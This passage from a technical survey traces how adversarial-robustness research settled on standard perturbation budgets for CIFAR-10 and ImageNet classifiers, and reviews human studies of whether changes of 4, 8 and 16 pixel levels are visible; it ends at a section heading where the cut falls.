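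At a budget of 2 levels, the free model classified 43.4% of images correctly under a 100-step untargeted attack. At 4 levels, a model of the same size classified 31.8% correctly, and a larger one 36.0%. A budget of 2 levels was enough to defeat an undefended network, which classified about 0.05% correctly.

Shafahi and colleagues had two earlier results to compare against for a budget of 2 levels. Uesato and colleagues had used that budget to break three ImageNet defenses, and the first certified defense for ImageNet had reached 12% accuracy at an L2 radius of 3. Shafahi and colleagues treat that radius as roughly equal to 2 levels under L∞. This fits a 224 × 224 pixel image, where moving every value by 2 levels gives an L2 norm of √150,528 × 2/255, or 3.04.

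Later papers chose their budgets to match earlier work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained with a single attack step from a random starting point and cut the training time to about 12 hours. They tested at 2/255 and 4/255 to compare their results with free training, and gave no other reason for the two values. Their accuracy was 43.4% at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, close to what they got when they ran free training themselves. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) used ImageNet budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and justified them only as "following" earlier papers, which it cited.

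Its results for free training also show what defenders would have faced at a larger budget:

| Budget | Unaltered images | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| 4/255 | 63.4% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 52.1% | 12.9% |

Picking a budget this way is practical because researchers cannot compare methods that all score close to zero, and at 4/255 there was room to improve. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reported 47% at that budget, measured on the first 1,000 test images, with a method that trains the network to respond almost linearly to small changes. But the difficulty of defending against changes of 16 levels does not limit what an attacker can do. Researchers can use a budget based on what current training can handle to measure progress among defenses, but not to determine whether 4 levels is the right amount of protection.

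The smaller budget also reflects how fine-grained ImageNet's classes are. Untargeted attacks are hard to defend against partly because some classes barely differ, so a dataset with one class for all dogs might have allowed a larger ε, even with the same photographs and viewers.

Kurakin and colleagues had already tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in 2016, and 4 was the smallest budget in the NIPS contest. RobustBench later adopted 4/255 on the understanding that perturbations of that size don't change an image's correct label. The papers on free and fast training had not justified 4/255 on that ground or by what viewers can see.

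The change was neither immediate nor complete. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) still requires a constant prediction within 16/255 and tests mainly with targeted attacks, on the grounds that confusing similar dog breeds makes comparisons less meaningful. Qin and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their headline result at 4/255 is accuracy under untargeted attacks, but at 16/255 they emphasize how often a targeted attack produces the attacker's chosen label. Results at the two budgets therefore differ in the attacker's goal as well as the size of the perturbation.

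### Why transfer attacks use a larger budget

Transfer attacks mostly fail at small budgets. TSAIL, which won the defense track in 2017, also won both attack tracks, using the method described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). An ordinary iterative attack follows the gradient of one model so closely that the result often fools only that model. TSAIL's version adds up the gradients from earlier steps, which keeps the direction steadier. The paper sets the budget at 16, the contest's maximum, without giving a reason.

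Their results suggest one. They built images against Inception v3 and tried them both on that network and on ResNet-152, a network that the attack had not seen:

| Attack at ε = 16 | Fools Inception v3 | Fools ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 16.2% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100.0% | 35.6% |

When Dong and colleagues varied the budget from 1 to 40 levels, the iterative attacks soon reached 100% success against the known network, while their success against the unseen one grew roughly linearly. Success starts from zero because both networks classified all the test images correctly before the attack. On that trend, the two iterative attacks would fool ResNet-152 on about 4% and 9% of images at 4 levels. That five-point gap is harder to measure reliably than the nineteen-point gap at 16 levels, which makes 16 a convenient setting for comparing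 transfer methods.

Besides a large budget, the attack method and source network can help images transfer. Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once with momentum, and the resulting images fooled a held-out Inception v3 87.9% of the time. Robust networks can also make good sources. Kannan and colleagues used a model trained with logit pairing to build images that cut the accuracy of a leading defense against transfer attacks from 66.6% to 47.1%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the same effect with networks from free adversarial training.

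Dong and colleagues also used 16 to set their L2 budget. They allowed a distance of 16√N, where N is the number of values in the image. This is the length of a change that moves every value by 16 levels, so any justification for the L2 budget comes from the L∞ budget.

They point out that a better attack could reach the same success rate with a smaller change, which people would find harder to see. But their main comparisons hold the budget at 16 and report how many more images the new method fools, rather than the budget each method needs to reach the same success rate.

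## CIFAR-10: how 8/255 and 0.5 became standard and were copied

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported the first strong results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of eight pixel levels (8/255), a number they stated without deriving. Researchers still use that budget on CIFAR-10, whereas on ImageNet defenders moved to smaller budgets, partly because their models could not withstand larger ones.

### Eight levels without a derivation

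Mądry and colleagues first mention the CIFAR-10 budget in an experiment on network size, where they say only that they constructed the attacks with ε = 8. They repeat it when they list the training attack's settings, next to the number and size of the steps, again without giving a reason.

The closest thing to a reason comes earlier in the paper, in a general discussion of which changes an attacker may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues want the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity. They use the L∞ limit because Goodfellow and colleagues had already studied it as a natural choice, and they leave fuller notions of similarity to future research. This explains why there is a limit and partly why it is an L∞ limit. The same reasoning would support a limit of 4 or 12 levels equally well, because the paper does not compare how CIFAR-10 images look at different budgets.

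Mądry's teaching material from the following spring is no more specific. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain that the perturbation must be small so that it does not completely change the image. They advise thinking carefully about the problem in each domain before choosing which perturbations to allow, and they mention alternatives to norms, such as small rotations. For the rest of the lecture, they assume an L∞ limit without giving ε a value.

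Kurakin and colleagues had already used 8 as one of their budgets on ImageNet in 2016. Mądry and colleagues cite that work and may have taken the value from it, but they don't say so.

Their results do show why eight levels was a useful size for the experiment. They trained the same wide network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8:

| Training method | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
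|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Training on PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks did better on images altered by those attacks than on unaltered ones, but failed almost completely under PGD. The contrast would probably have been weaker at smaller budgets. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is often close to linear over short distances, so a one-step attack finds nearly the same images as PGD and is reasonable to train against. At eight levels, this was no longer true, and PGD training gave a clear advantage. Mądry and colleagues call the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

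A budget is convenient for research if ordinary networks fail at it and the best defense classifies about half the images correctly, because the score can then rise for better methods and fall for worse ones. But that convenience depends on the networks of 2017. For example, making the network ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8% and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%.

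### A contest at the same value

The team also invited others to attack its network. Under the rules in *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), entrants submit an altered version of the whole test set in which no pixel value has moved by more than 8.0 on the 0-to-255 scale. The rules give no reason for this limit. The contest's stated purpose was to clarify the state of the art, and the organisers hoped it would also encourage a format that makes defenses easier to reproduce and compare. That purpose requires everyone to use the same limit, but it does not favour 8 over any other number.

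As in their MNIST contest, the organisers at first kept the network's parameters secret. Their own best transfer attack left the secret network with 63.39% accuracy, and the leaderboard for that phase lists no outside entry that did better. In December 2017 they released the parameters and opened a second leaderboard:

| Attack with full knowledge of the network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step (organisers) | December 2017 | 54.92% |
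| PGD, 20 steps (organisers) | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random starts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |

Eight months of outside effort therefore lowered the score by 2.3 points, and most of that drop came from running the organisers' own attack from ten starting points instead of one. Many other defenses of the period failed when someone attacked them properly. A defense whose score held up was a natural reference point for later papers, which had to use its budget to compare new methods with it.

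Members of the same MIT group chose budgets to suit the question they were studying. In 2018, they trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255, half the usual value, to study how robust training changes the features a network relies on. For illustrations, they let the attack go up to 0.125, or about 32/255, so that the changes would be visible. They considered training at that size impossible because such changes could turn an image into a member of another class, and they found that smaller budgets were enough to make networks rely on the more robust features.

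### The DeepSec dispute

An argument over DeepSec in early 2019 shows how far the convention had formed. DeepSec, presented at a leading security conference that year, was a software platform for comparing many attacks and defenses under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, it used L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, or 25.5 and 51 pixel levels.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, called these budgets too large to be meaningful. He argued that a limit is meant to ensure that the true label cannot change, and that the two values are roughly three and six times what researchers typically study.

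DeepSec also included tests at 0.5 and 0.6, where the argument about labels is decisive. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can turn every image grey, and can also set any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, since even a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4. That range covers 51 levels, enough to replace a picture of a cat with a low-contrast picture of a dog.

The large budgets also exposed a weakness in the attacks. DeepSec reported that an attacker on MNIST was less likely to succeed at 0.6 than at 0.2. The best possible attack cannot do worse with a larger budget, since that budget includes every change a smaller one allows. One likely cause is the test's use of the one-step attack, which can overshoot a smaller change that would have worked.

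Carlini also questions whether DeepSec tested the defense by Mądry and colleagues fairly. They claimed robustness only under L∞ and only up to about 0.031, but DeepSec tested their method at larger budgets and against attacks designed for other norms, then averaged the results. A 60% average would mean that the defense withstands 60% of attempts by an attacker who picks L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and a limit on the number of changed pixels 5%, and then picks an attack at random. No real attacker would behave like this. Testing a defense outside its stated limits can be informative, but Carlini asks researchers to say when they do it.

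The two sides had also argued publicly on GitHub, where Carlini (2019) wrote in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.1. DeepSec's developers answered that the literature had no uniform standard, that budgets in related papers ranged from 0 to 32 levels, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had already used 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

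Carlini responded with a list of eight papers that had used the dataset:

- Three used 8 levels, including the paper by Mądry and colleagues.
- One used 4 levels for its iterative attacks.
- One used 0.013 or 0.0085, which is about 3.3 or 2.2 levels.
- Two used several budgets, one testing 2, 8 and 16 levels and the other a range from 1 to 32.
- One used attacks without a fixed limit.

A budget of 8 is the most common single value on this list, but only three of the eight papers used it alone. The developers were right that there was no uniform standard. They also noted that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 8 but tested at budgets up to 30. Carlini agreed that testing a range is good practice, particularly for showing that accuracy falls to zero at very large budgets. But he thought a researcher who reports only one budget should choose a representative value, and he knew of no paper that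 had studied only 16 or 32 levels on CIFAR-10.

The argument about labels is a good reason to reject 0.6 and perhaps 0.1. Using it to choose between 4, 8 and 12 levels would require evidence about how people read images at those perturbation sizes, and neither side offered any. Researchers can instead follow precedent, which grows stronger with each paper that does so. RobustBench later fixed 8/255 for everyone on its leaderboard.

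### Why an earlier 0.1 was a different quantity

DeepSec misinterpreted the 0.1 budget it cited from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied their attack to a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10. Preprocessing rescales pixel values and can also mix the values of different pixels, so a change of 0.1 after preprocessing is not a change of 25.5 levels in the original image. If the preprocessing only rescaled the values, one could convert the budget by multiplying by a constant. If it also mixed pixels, a uniform change after preprocessing would correspond to an uneven change in the original, and no single budget on the original pixels would be equivalent.

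Carlini set the precedent aside for a different reason. The 0.1 appears in a single paragraph about how linearly networks respond to large steps, not in a test of a defense. An experiment on linearity needs a step large enough to produce a clear effect, and that step doesn't have to be a fair size for testing a defense.

The contest rules avoided the problem by stating the limit in the original image's 0-to-255 pixel values. Mądry and colleagues' networks also standardise each image, but the limit applies to the pixels before that step.

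Reviewers could also object that a budget was too small. In 2019, a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS complained that ε = 2 on ImageNet was "too small a value to reflect the robustness of the model". The scale was again unclear to the reviewer, who added "over 255?" in brackets.

### When 8/255 is slightly less than eight levels

Researchers who follow the convention do not all use exactly the same number. Some divide 8 by 255, the highest pixel value, and others by 256, the number of possible values. Others round to 0.031, as Carlini does when giving the limit used by Mądry and colleagues.

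| Written as | Decimal value | Pixel levels | Whole levels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.03137 | 8 | 8 |
| 8/256 | 0.03125 | 7.97 | 7 |
| 0.031 | 0.03100 | 7.91 | 7 |

For attack software that works with real numbers, a budget of 0.031 is only slightly smaller than 8/255, by about 1.2%. The PGD-trained network in Mądry and colleagues' experiment lost 41.5 points of accuracy as the attack budget rose from zero to eight levels, an average of 5.2 points per level. At that rate, using 0.031 instead of 8/255 would raise its score by about half a point. This is a rough estimate, since accuracy need not fall at a constant rate, but half a point can matter when two defenses score almost the same.

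The difference is larger for images saved as 8-bit files, where changes have to be whole levels. An image that stays within 0.031 can differ from the original by at most seven levels, so each pixel value has 15 possible settings rather than 17. At the same average rate, the missing level would account for about five points. If the software rounds 7.91 levels up to 8, the saved image exceeds the stated limit, and a strict checker would reject it.

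The GitHub argument contains a larger slip of this kind. Carlini gives DeepSec's main CIFAR-10 budget as 32 and as 32/256, which is 0.125. The budget was 0.1, or 25.5 levels. Both figures are far above 8 levels, so the mistake does not affect the argument, but it shows how easily people misstate a budget when converting between scales.

### The L2 budget of 0.5

The origin of 0.5, the standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10, is less clear. Mądry and colleagues tested their 2017 network with L2 attacks of various sizes, but trained it only against L∞ attacks and did not propose a standard L2 budget. In 2018, the MIT group used 0.314. By 2019, its members were using 0.5 and calling it a relatively standard benchmark, without deriving it. It seems to have become standard at about the same time as 8/255, with even less discussion.

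The same researchers were more open about how they chose budgets for larger images. They started from 0.5 and scaled it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. Changing each of n values by s gives an L2 norm of s√n, so an image with k times as many values needs a budget √k times as large to keep s the same. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, which gives a budget of √49 × 0.5 = 3.5. The researchers used 3.5 for a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird", and 3 for the full dataset.

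Dividing each budget by √n shows how much it allows every value to move at once:

| Dataset and year | L2 budget | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 | 0.314 | 1.4 levels |
| Simplified ImageNet, 2018 | 1 | 0.7 levels |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | 0.5 | 2.3 levels |
| Simplified ImageNet, 2019 | 3.5 | 2.3 levels |
| ImageNet, 2019 | 3 | 2.0 levels |

The 2018 budgets do not follow the rule. For a change spread evenly across the image, the CIFAR-10 budget allowed about twice as much change per pixel as the simplified ImageNet budget.

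A sensible argument supports square-root scaling. Suppose someone enlarges an altered CIFAR-10 image by replacing each pixel with a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels. The picture and the alteration look the same, only bigger, but the alteration's L2 norm is seven times as large. A fixed L2 budget would therefore exclude the enlarged versions of some changes it allowed at the original size.

But ImageNet photographs contain fine detail that a 32 × 32 image cannot show, and some ImageNet classes differ only in such detail. The larger budget also permits more concentrated changes. An attacker with a budget of 3.5 can move 12 values across their entire range, enough to turn four black pixels white, whereas an attacker with 0.5 can move a single value by at most half its range.

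The enlargement argument also conflicts with the standard L∞ budgets. Enlarging an image does not affect the largest change to any one value, so by the same reasoning the ImageNet budget should also be 8/255, but it is usually 4/255. Researchers who use 0.5 and 3 under L2 together with 8/255 and 4/255 under L∞ are therefore scaling their budgets from small images to large ones by two different rules.

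These problems hardly mattered for the 2019 work, because the researchers wanted to use robust classifiers to generate and edit images. They reported that the exact budget made little difference, and that a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results as one trained at 0.5. They had too little computing power to search for the best values, and suggested that future researchers might set ε by aiming for a desired robust accuracy. Doubling the budget can change the result of a security test a great deal, as it did for ImageNet defenses between 2 and 4 levels, so a budget that worked well for generating images needs a separate justification when it is used to test security.

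### Copying budgets to new data

Recent work also applies 8/255 to kinds of images it was not originally chosen for. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) present a fast form of adversarial training that needs only one attack step per batch. They intend it to work on any dataset without new tuning, and they set the budget to 8/255 unless they state otherwise. They test it on CIFAR-10, other sets of everyday photographs and two sets of small medical images.

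One of the medical sets, PathMNIST, contains microscope images of tissue. Teymourian and colleagues observe that its textures are finer than those of CIFAR-10 and that images from different classes lie closer together, and they give this as a reason why robustness is hard to achieve on PathMNIST. It is also a reason to check the budget. The closer two images from different classes are, the more likely it is that allowed changes can turn both into the same image, which no classifier can label correctly for both. Eight levels may still be small enough for PathMNIST, but the use of that budget on CIFAR-10 isn't evidence that it is.

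The results at 8/255 also differ greatly between datasets. ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks:

| One-step training method | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic one-step | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
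| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM and AAER come close to SORA on ImageNet-100 but fail on PathMNIST, so a budget of 8/255 can be manageable on one dataset and too large for most fast methods on another. It is also twice the usual ImageNet budget.

Teymourian and colleagues identify a further problem with training at one fixed size. They took a model trained at 8/255 that had collapsed in the same way as Mądry and colleagues' one-step network, and tested it with one-step attacks of other sizes. It was still accurate at 6/255 but much less accurate at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting: the model can handle changes of the size used in training but has become fragile to smaller ones. SORA counters this by varying the step size for each pixel value and adjusting the maximum step during training. On CIFAR-10, it used the largest permitted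 step almost throughout, while on PathMNIST it changed the step repeatedly.

Another 2026 paper on medical images, *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), uses half the budget, 4/255. It describes this value as "commonly used for image data" and cites RobustBench, which uses it for ImageNet. But Mouton and colleagues shrink their images to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, for which RobustBench uses 8/255. PathMNIST is one of their five datasets too, so researchers tested models on it at both budgets in the same year, and each budget had a precedent from everyday photographs.

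In this study, the budget helps to define what the researchers are looking for. They call a feature nonrobust if it helps a network recognise a class but an attack within ε can make it point to a different class. To find out whether such features are useful, they proceed in four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary medical images.
2. Alter each image that it classifies correctly, by at most 4/255, until it predicts a randomly chosen wrong class.
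3. Label each altered image with that wrong class and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST (averaged over classes), compared with about 11% for guessing. Mouton and colleagues conclude that it must have learned from nonrobust features, since the features that people can recognise still belonged to the original class. This conclusion assumes that the budget is too small to change what people recognise. They suggest, as an intuition rather than a test result, that even a trained radiologist would see the altered images as unchanged but wrongly labelled. If a change of four levels could hide or imitate a diagnostically relevant detail, a specialist might be able to see some of what the network learned. With a larger ε, more features would also count as nonrobust.

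The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses 4 as its primary L1 budget for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. An attacker with a budget of 4 can move four values across their full range or 127 values by eight levels each. Spreading that budget evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by only a third of a level, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

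The increase in the L1 budget from 4 on CIFAR-10 to 20 on 224 × 224 images doesn't match either of the obvious scaling rules. The L1 norm of an even change grows in proportion to the number of values, so keeping the change per value constant would require a budget 49 times as large, or 196. Multiplying by seven, as for L2, would give 28. Spread evenly, a budget of 20 changes each value in the larger image about a tenth as much as a budget of 4 does on CIFAR-10.

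Shirian and colleagues show that attacks with the same L1 budget, which limits the total change to an image, can distribute that change differently. They kept the budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value. On standard models, the smallest cap that preserved at least 95% of an attack's original success ranged from 2 to 32 levels, depending on the attack, the model and the dataset. For example, one attack on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16 levels. Results varied more on models with adversarial training. Shirian and colleagues conclude that no single cap suits every case.

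Small ImageNet-style budgets have also spread to vision-language encoders, which convert images and text into a shared numerical form. Researchers generally train robust versions with budgets between 1/255 and 4/255. Other systems use these encoders to describe pictures, answer questions about them or read text in them. A change that leaves a photograph of a dog recognisable could make small print harder to read, so a budget that is safe for naming objects may not be safe for these tasks.

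## Whether people can see changes of 4, 8 and 16 pixel levels

Kurakin and colleagues expected people to see changes of up to 16 levels as slight noise at most. Other researchers later tested viewers, and the results depend on the task. A viewer comparing two pictures side by side only has to find a difference, while a viewer shown a single picture has to judge whether it looks natural. People can also notice a change without minding it, and a change they don't notice can still sway their choice between two classes.

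### Judging a single picture

Someone who sees a photograph online usually has no original to compare it with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested 330 people in this situation. Each person looked at 50 bird images of 224 × 224 pixels and decided whether each had been altered. The images were the original and four copies of each of ten photographs, with the copies altered by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

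Participants almost always missed changes of 1 level. They identified most of the images altered by 4 levels, and over 80% of those altered by 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful". They think robustness to attacks with small budgets matters more, because a human operator is unlikely to catch them.

Detection rates can mislead here, because four in five images were altered and someone who answered "altered" every time would have caught them all. But that person would also have caught the 1-level changes, so the participants must have relied on what they saw. They had some advantages over an ordinary viewer, because the instructions showed them an example of 8-level noise and they could compare several versions of each bird from memory.

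### Comparing two pictures side by side

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, wanted to alter photographs of faces so that an image generator trained on them could not learn to imitate the person. To test whether people could see the changes, they showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of photographs at each of three budgets, with each pair made up of an original and its altered version. The volunteers could answer that the first picture was altered, that the second was, or that the two were the same. They were wrong in 65.0% of cases at 4/255, 39.2% at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255.

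Xu and colleagues interpret the 35% of correct answers at 4/255 as chance, since someone who guesses among three answers is right a third of the time. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "the same" was always wrong. An honest viewer who saw no difference would give that answer and score 0%. The result could therefore mean that the volunteers saw almost nothing, or that they saw the change in about a third of the pairs. The table gives both extremes, assuming that anyone who saw the change picked the right photograph:

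| Budget | Correct answers | Changes seen, if the others guessed among all three answers | Changes seen, if the others answered "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% | 2.5% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 41% | 61% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 82% | 88% |

The number of "the same" answers would show which extreme assumption is closer to the truth, but the paper reports only the total error rate. Under either assumption, the volunteers saw at least four in ten changes at 8/255 and at least eight in ten at 16/255.

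Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, also asked whether people found the changes annoying. They attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a photograph, then showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, always with the original on the left. Participants rated each difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (perceptible and annoying). The mean rating stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8 levels and was above 2.5 at 16 and 32.

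Shah and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the ratings to estimate how often people would notice a change or find it annoying. Most of these estimates are too low. They match a calculation that counts only scores above 2 as noticing the change and only scores above 3 as finding it annoying, although 3 was the highest score anyone could give.

The mean ratings alone put firmer limits on how often people noticed a change. At 8 levels, the mean was 1.96, which is 0.96 above the lowest possible rating. People noticed 96% of the changes if they gave each one they noticed a 2, or 48% if they gave each a 3, because a 3 is two points above the lowest rating.

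| Levels | Mean rating | Noticed (published estimate) | Noticed (limits from the mean) | Annoying (published estimate) | Annoying (limits from the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 7–14% | 0.0% | 0–7% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 8–15% | 0.0% | 0–8% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 22–44% | 0.4% | 0–22% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 48–96% | 9.7% | 0–48% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 77–100% | 25.4% | 54–77% |
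| 32 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 93–100% | 36.7% | 86–93% |

At 16 levels, participants therefore found more than half of the changes annoying, at least twice the published estimate. The ratings at 1 and 2 levels were nearly identical, which suggests that a few people reported differences they could not see.

Participants in these three studies were told to look for changes, so the results apply to careful inspection and not to someone scrolling past a photograph. People who inspect an image carefully notice changes of 8 levels roughly half the time or more, and changes of 16 levels most of the time. The evidence at 4 levels is mixed. Most participants in the bird study noticed such changes, but people comparing faces may have seen hardly any.

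### The just noticeable difference

In psychology, the just noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect. It varies between people and between attempts, so researchers measure it many times and report a typical value. Some AI papers use the term differently. In Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021), *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, it means the smallest distortion that changes a model's answer, which is not a measure of what people see.

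If a norm measured visibility correctly, all just-noticeable changes to a picture would have the same norm. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this. They had surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

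Sen and colleagues altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, in ten ways. Eight of these moved a chosen set of pixel values towards the middle of the range, all by the same number of levels. The sets ranged from a single red value to every value in the picture. The other two ways added noise from a one-step attack or from PGD, whose strength the researchers could adjust in both cases.

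Participants started from the original picture and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, stopping when they could just see a difference. They could also press the left arrow key to weaken the change, or return to the original. If they saw no difference after 128 steps, they could give up, and many did when only one red value was changing.

In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these trials, which left 42 of the 68 participants. The thresholds therefore come from attentive people who could look at the original whenever they wanted.

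| Picture | What changes | Values changed | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red values of random pixels | 288 | 57.5 levels |
| Panda | All three colours of random pixels | 288 | 31 levels |
| Panda | A square in the centre | 30,603 | 6 levels |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 levels |
| Panda | One-step attack | Whole picture | About 4 levels |
| Macaw | Whole picture | 268,203 | 8.5 levels |
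| Macaw | PGD attack | Whole picture | About 2 levels |
| Cat | Red values of random pixels | 288 | 62 levels |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 levels |
| Cat | A small rectangle in the centre | 288 | 35 levels |
| Cat | A square in the centre | 30,603 | 12 levels |

(Sen and colleagues report the two attack thresholds as totals for the picture. The table divides the one-step total by the number of values, and the L2 norm of the PGD noise by the square root of that number, to give a typical change per value.)

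The thresholds for the panda range from about 4 levels to 57.5, though they would all be the same if the L∞ norm matched what people can see. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows one-step noise at about twice the median participant's threshold. It also allows a change that the median participant would have missed, even though it alters every value in the panda picture by 8 levels.

The results also rule out every other norm of the same family. The p-norm of a change δ is

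‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

where p = 2 gives the L2 norm and a very large p approaches L∞. If a change moves s values by a levels each, its p-norm is a × s^(1/p). Two changes that affect the same number of values therefore have equal norms only if a is equal too, whatever p is. For the cat, people noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 levels, but needed 62 levels when the 288 values were scattered at random. No choice of p can make those two changes equal.

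Three other measures did no better:

- Earth mover's distance treats each image as a histogram of pixel values and measures how much it would take to turn one histogram into the other.
- Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local structure.
- Network distance compares how a classifier, in this case Inception v3, represents the two images internally.

People noticed scattered red values in the macaw image at a median network distance of 1.8, and PGD noise at 13.6.

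Sen and colleagues then compared measures and found that the 3-norm varied least across all the just noticeable images. It gives large changes more weight than L2 does but, unlike L∞, also depends on how many values change. Across the panda thresholds in the table, the largest L∞ norm is 14 times the smallest, compared with about 9 times for L2 and about 3 times for the 3-norm. Even a 3-norm budget would allow some changes that people easily notice and exclude others that they would miss.

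### Why visibility varies at the same budget

Changes are easier to see in smooth areas such as a clear sky than in foliage or fur. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) used this to design an attack that is harder to notice. They measured the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, which is higher where the values vary more, and changed only the pixels in high-entropy areas. An attack restricted in this way usually has to change the remaining pixels more, so the L∞ norm can go up even as the change becomes harder to see.

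In a test of the attack, 35 people looked at 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and decided whether the two pictures were identical or different. A third of the pairs were identical, a third contained an ordinary iterative attack, and a third contained the attack on textured areas. On average, participants noticed a difference in more than half of the pairs with the ordinary attack, but called most of the pairs with the textured attack identical. The two averages differed by about 2.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

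In a study by Göpfert and colleagues, participants called an original image and its textured attack identical significantly less often than they did two images that really were identical, so they must have spotted some of the changes. The paper's conclusion that people did not perceive these attacks as different from the originals is therefore stronger than its statistics support. The attacks had no fixed small budget, so the study does not give a detection rate for changes of 4, 8 or 16 levels.

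How visible a change is also depends on how the noise lines up with the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) added the same attack pattern to a picture in two ways, as computed and flipped left to right. Flipping doesn't alter the size of the changes, so both versions used the same budget, but people perceived the picture with the unflipped pattern as more distorted. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) observed informally that their attacks often disrupted or strengthened the edges of objects, and that a small change can look larger in a dark area, which may help explain this result.

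Visibility also depends on how large the image appears. Elsayed and colleagues displayed images 15.24 cm wide at a distance of 61 cm. At that size, each pixel of a 224-pixel image is about 0.7 mm wide, while each pixel of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image would be almost 5 mm wide and easy to see individually. At one screen pixel per image pixel, a CIFAR-10 image would be less than a centimetre wide on a typical desktop monitor, and much of the noise could blur together. None of these studies compared display sizes, and they used photographs larger than those in CIFAR-10. Their results at 8 levels are therefore only indirect evidence about CIFAR-10, for which 8/255 is the standard budget.

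The model an attacker targets may also affect whether people notice the changes. Göpfert and colleagues note that an attacker has to make larger changes to fool defended networks, and these leave visible traces. That explanation doesn't apply when the budget is fixed, but the pattern of the noise can still differ. Redgrave and Czajka cite earlier findings that adversarial training makes it easier for people to interpret which pixels a network relies on. If attacks on such a network concentrate on meaningful parts of the picture, people might notice them sooner, as they did with changes around the cat's eyes. But attacks that follow edges and texture might be harder to see. These studies did not directly compare robust and ordinary models at the same budget, which would be needed to settle the question.

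### Changes that sway a choice

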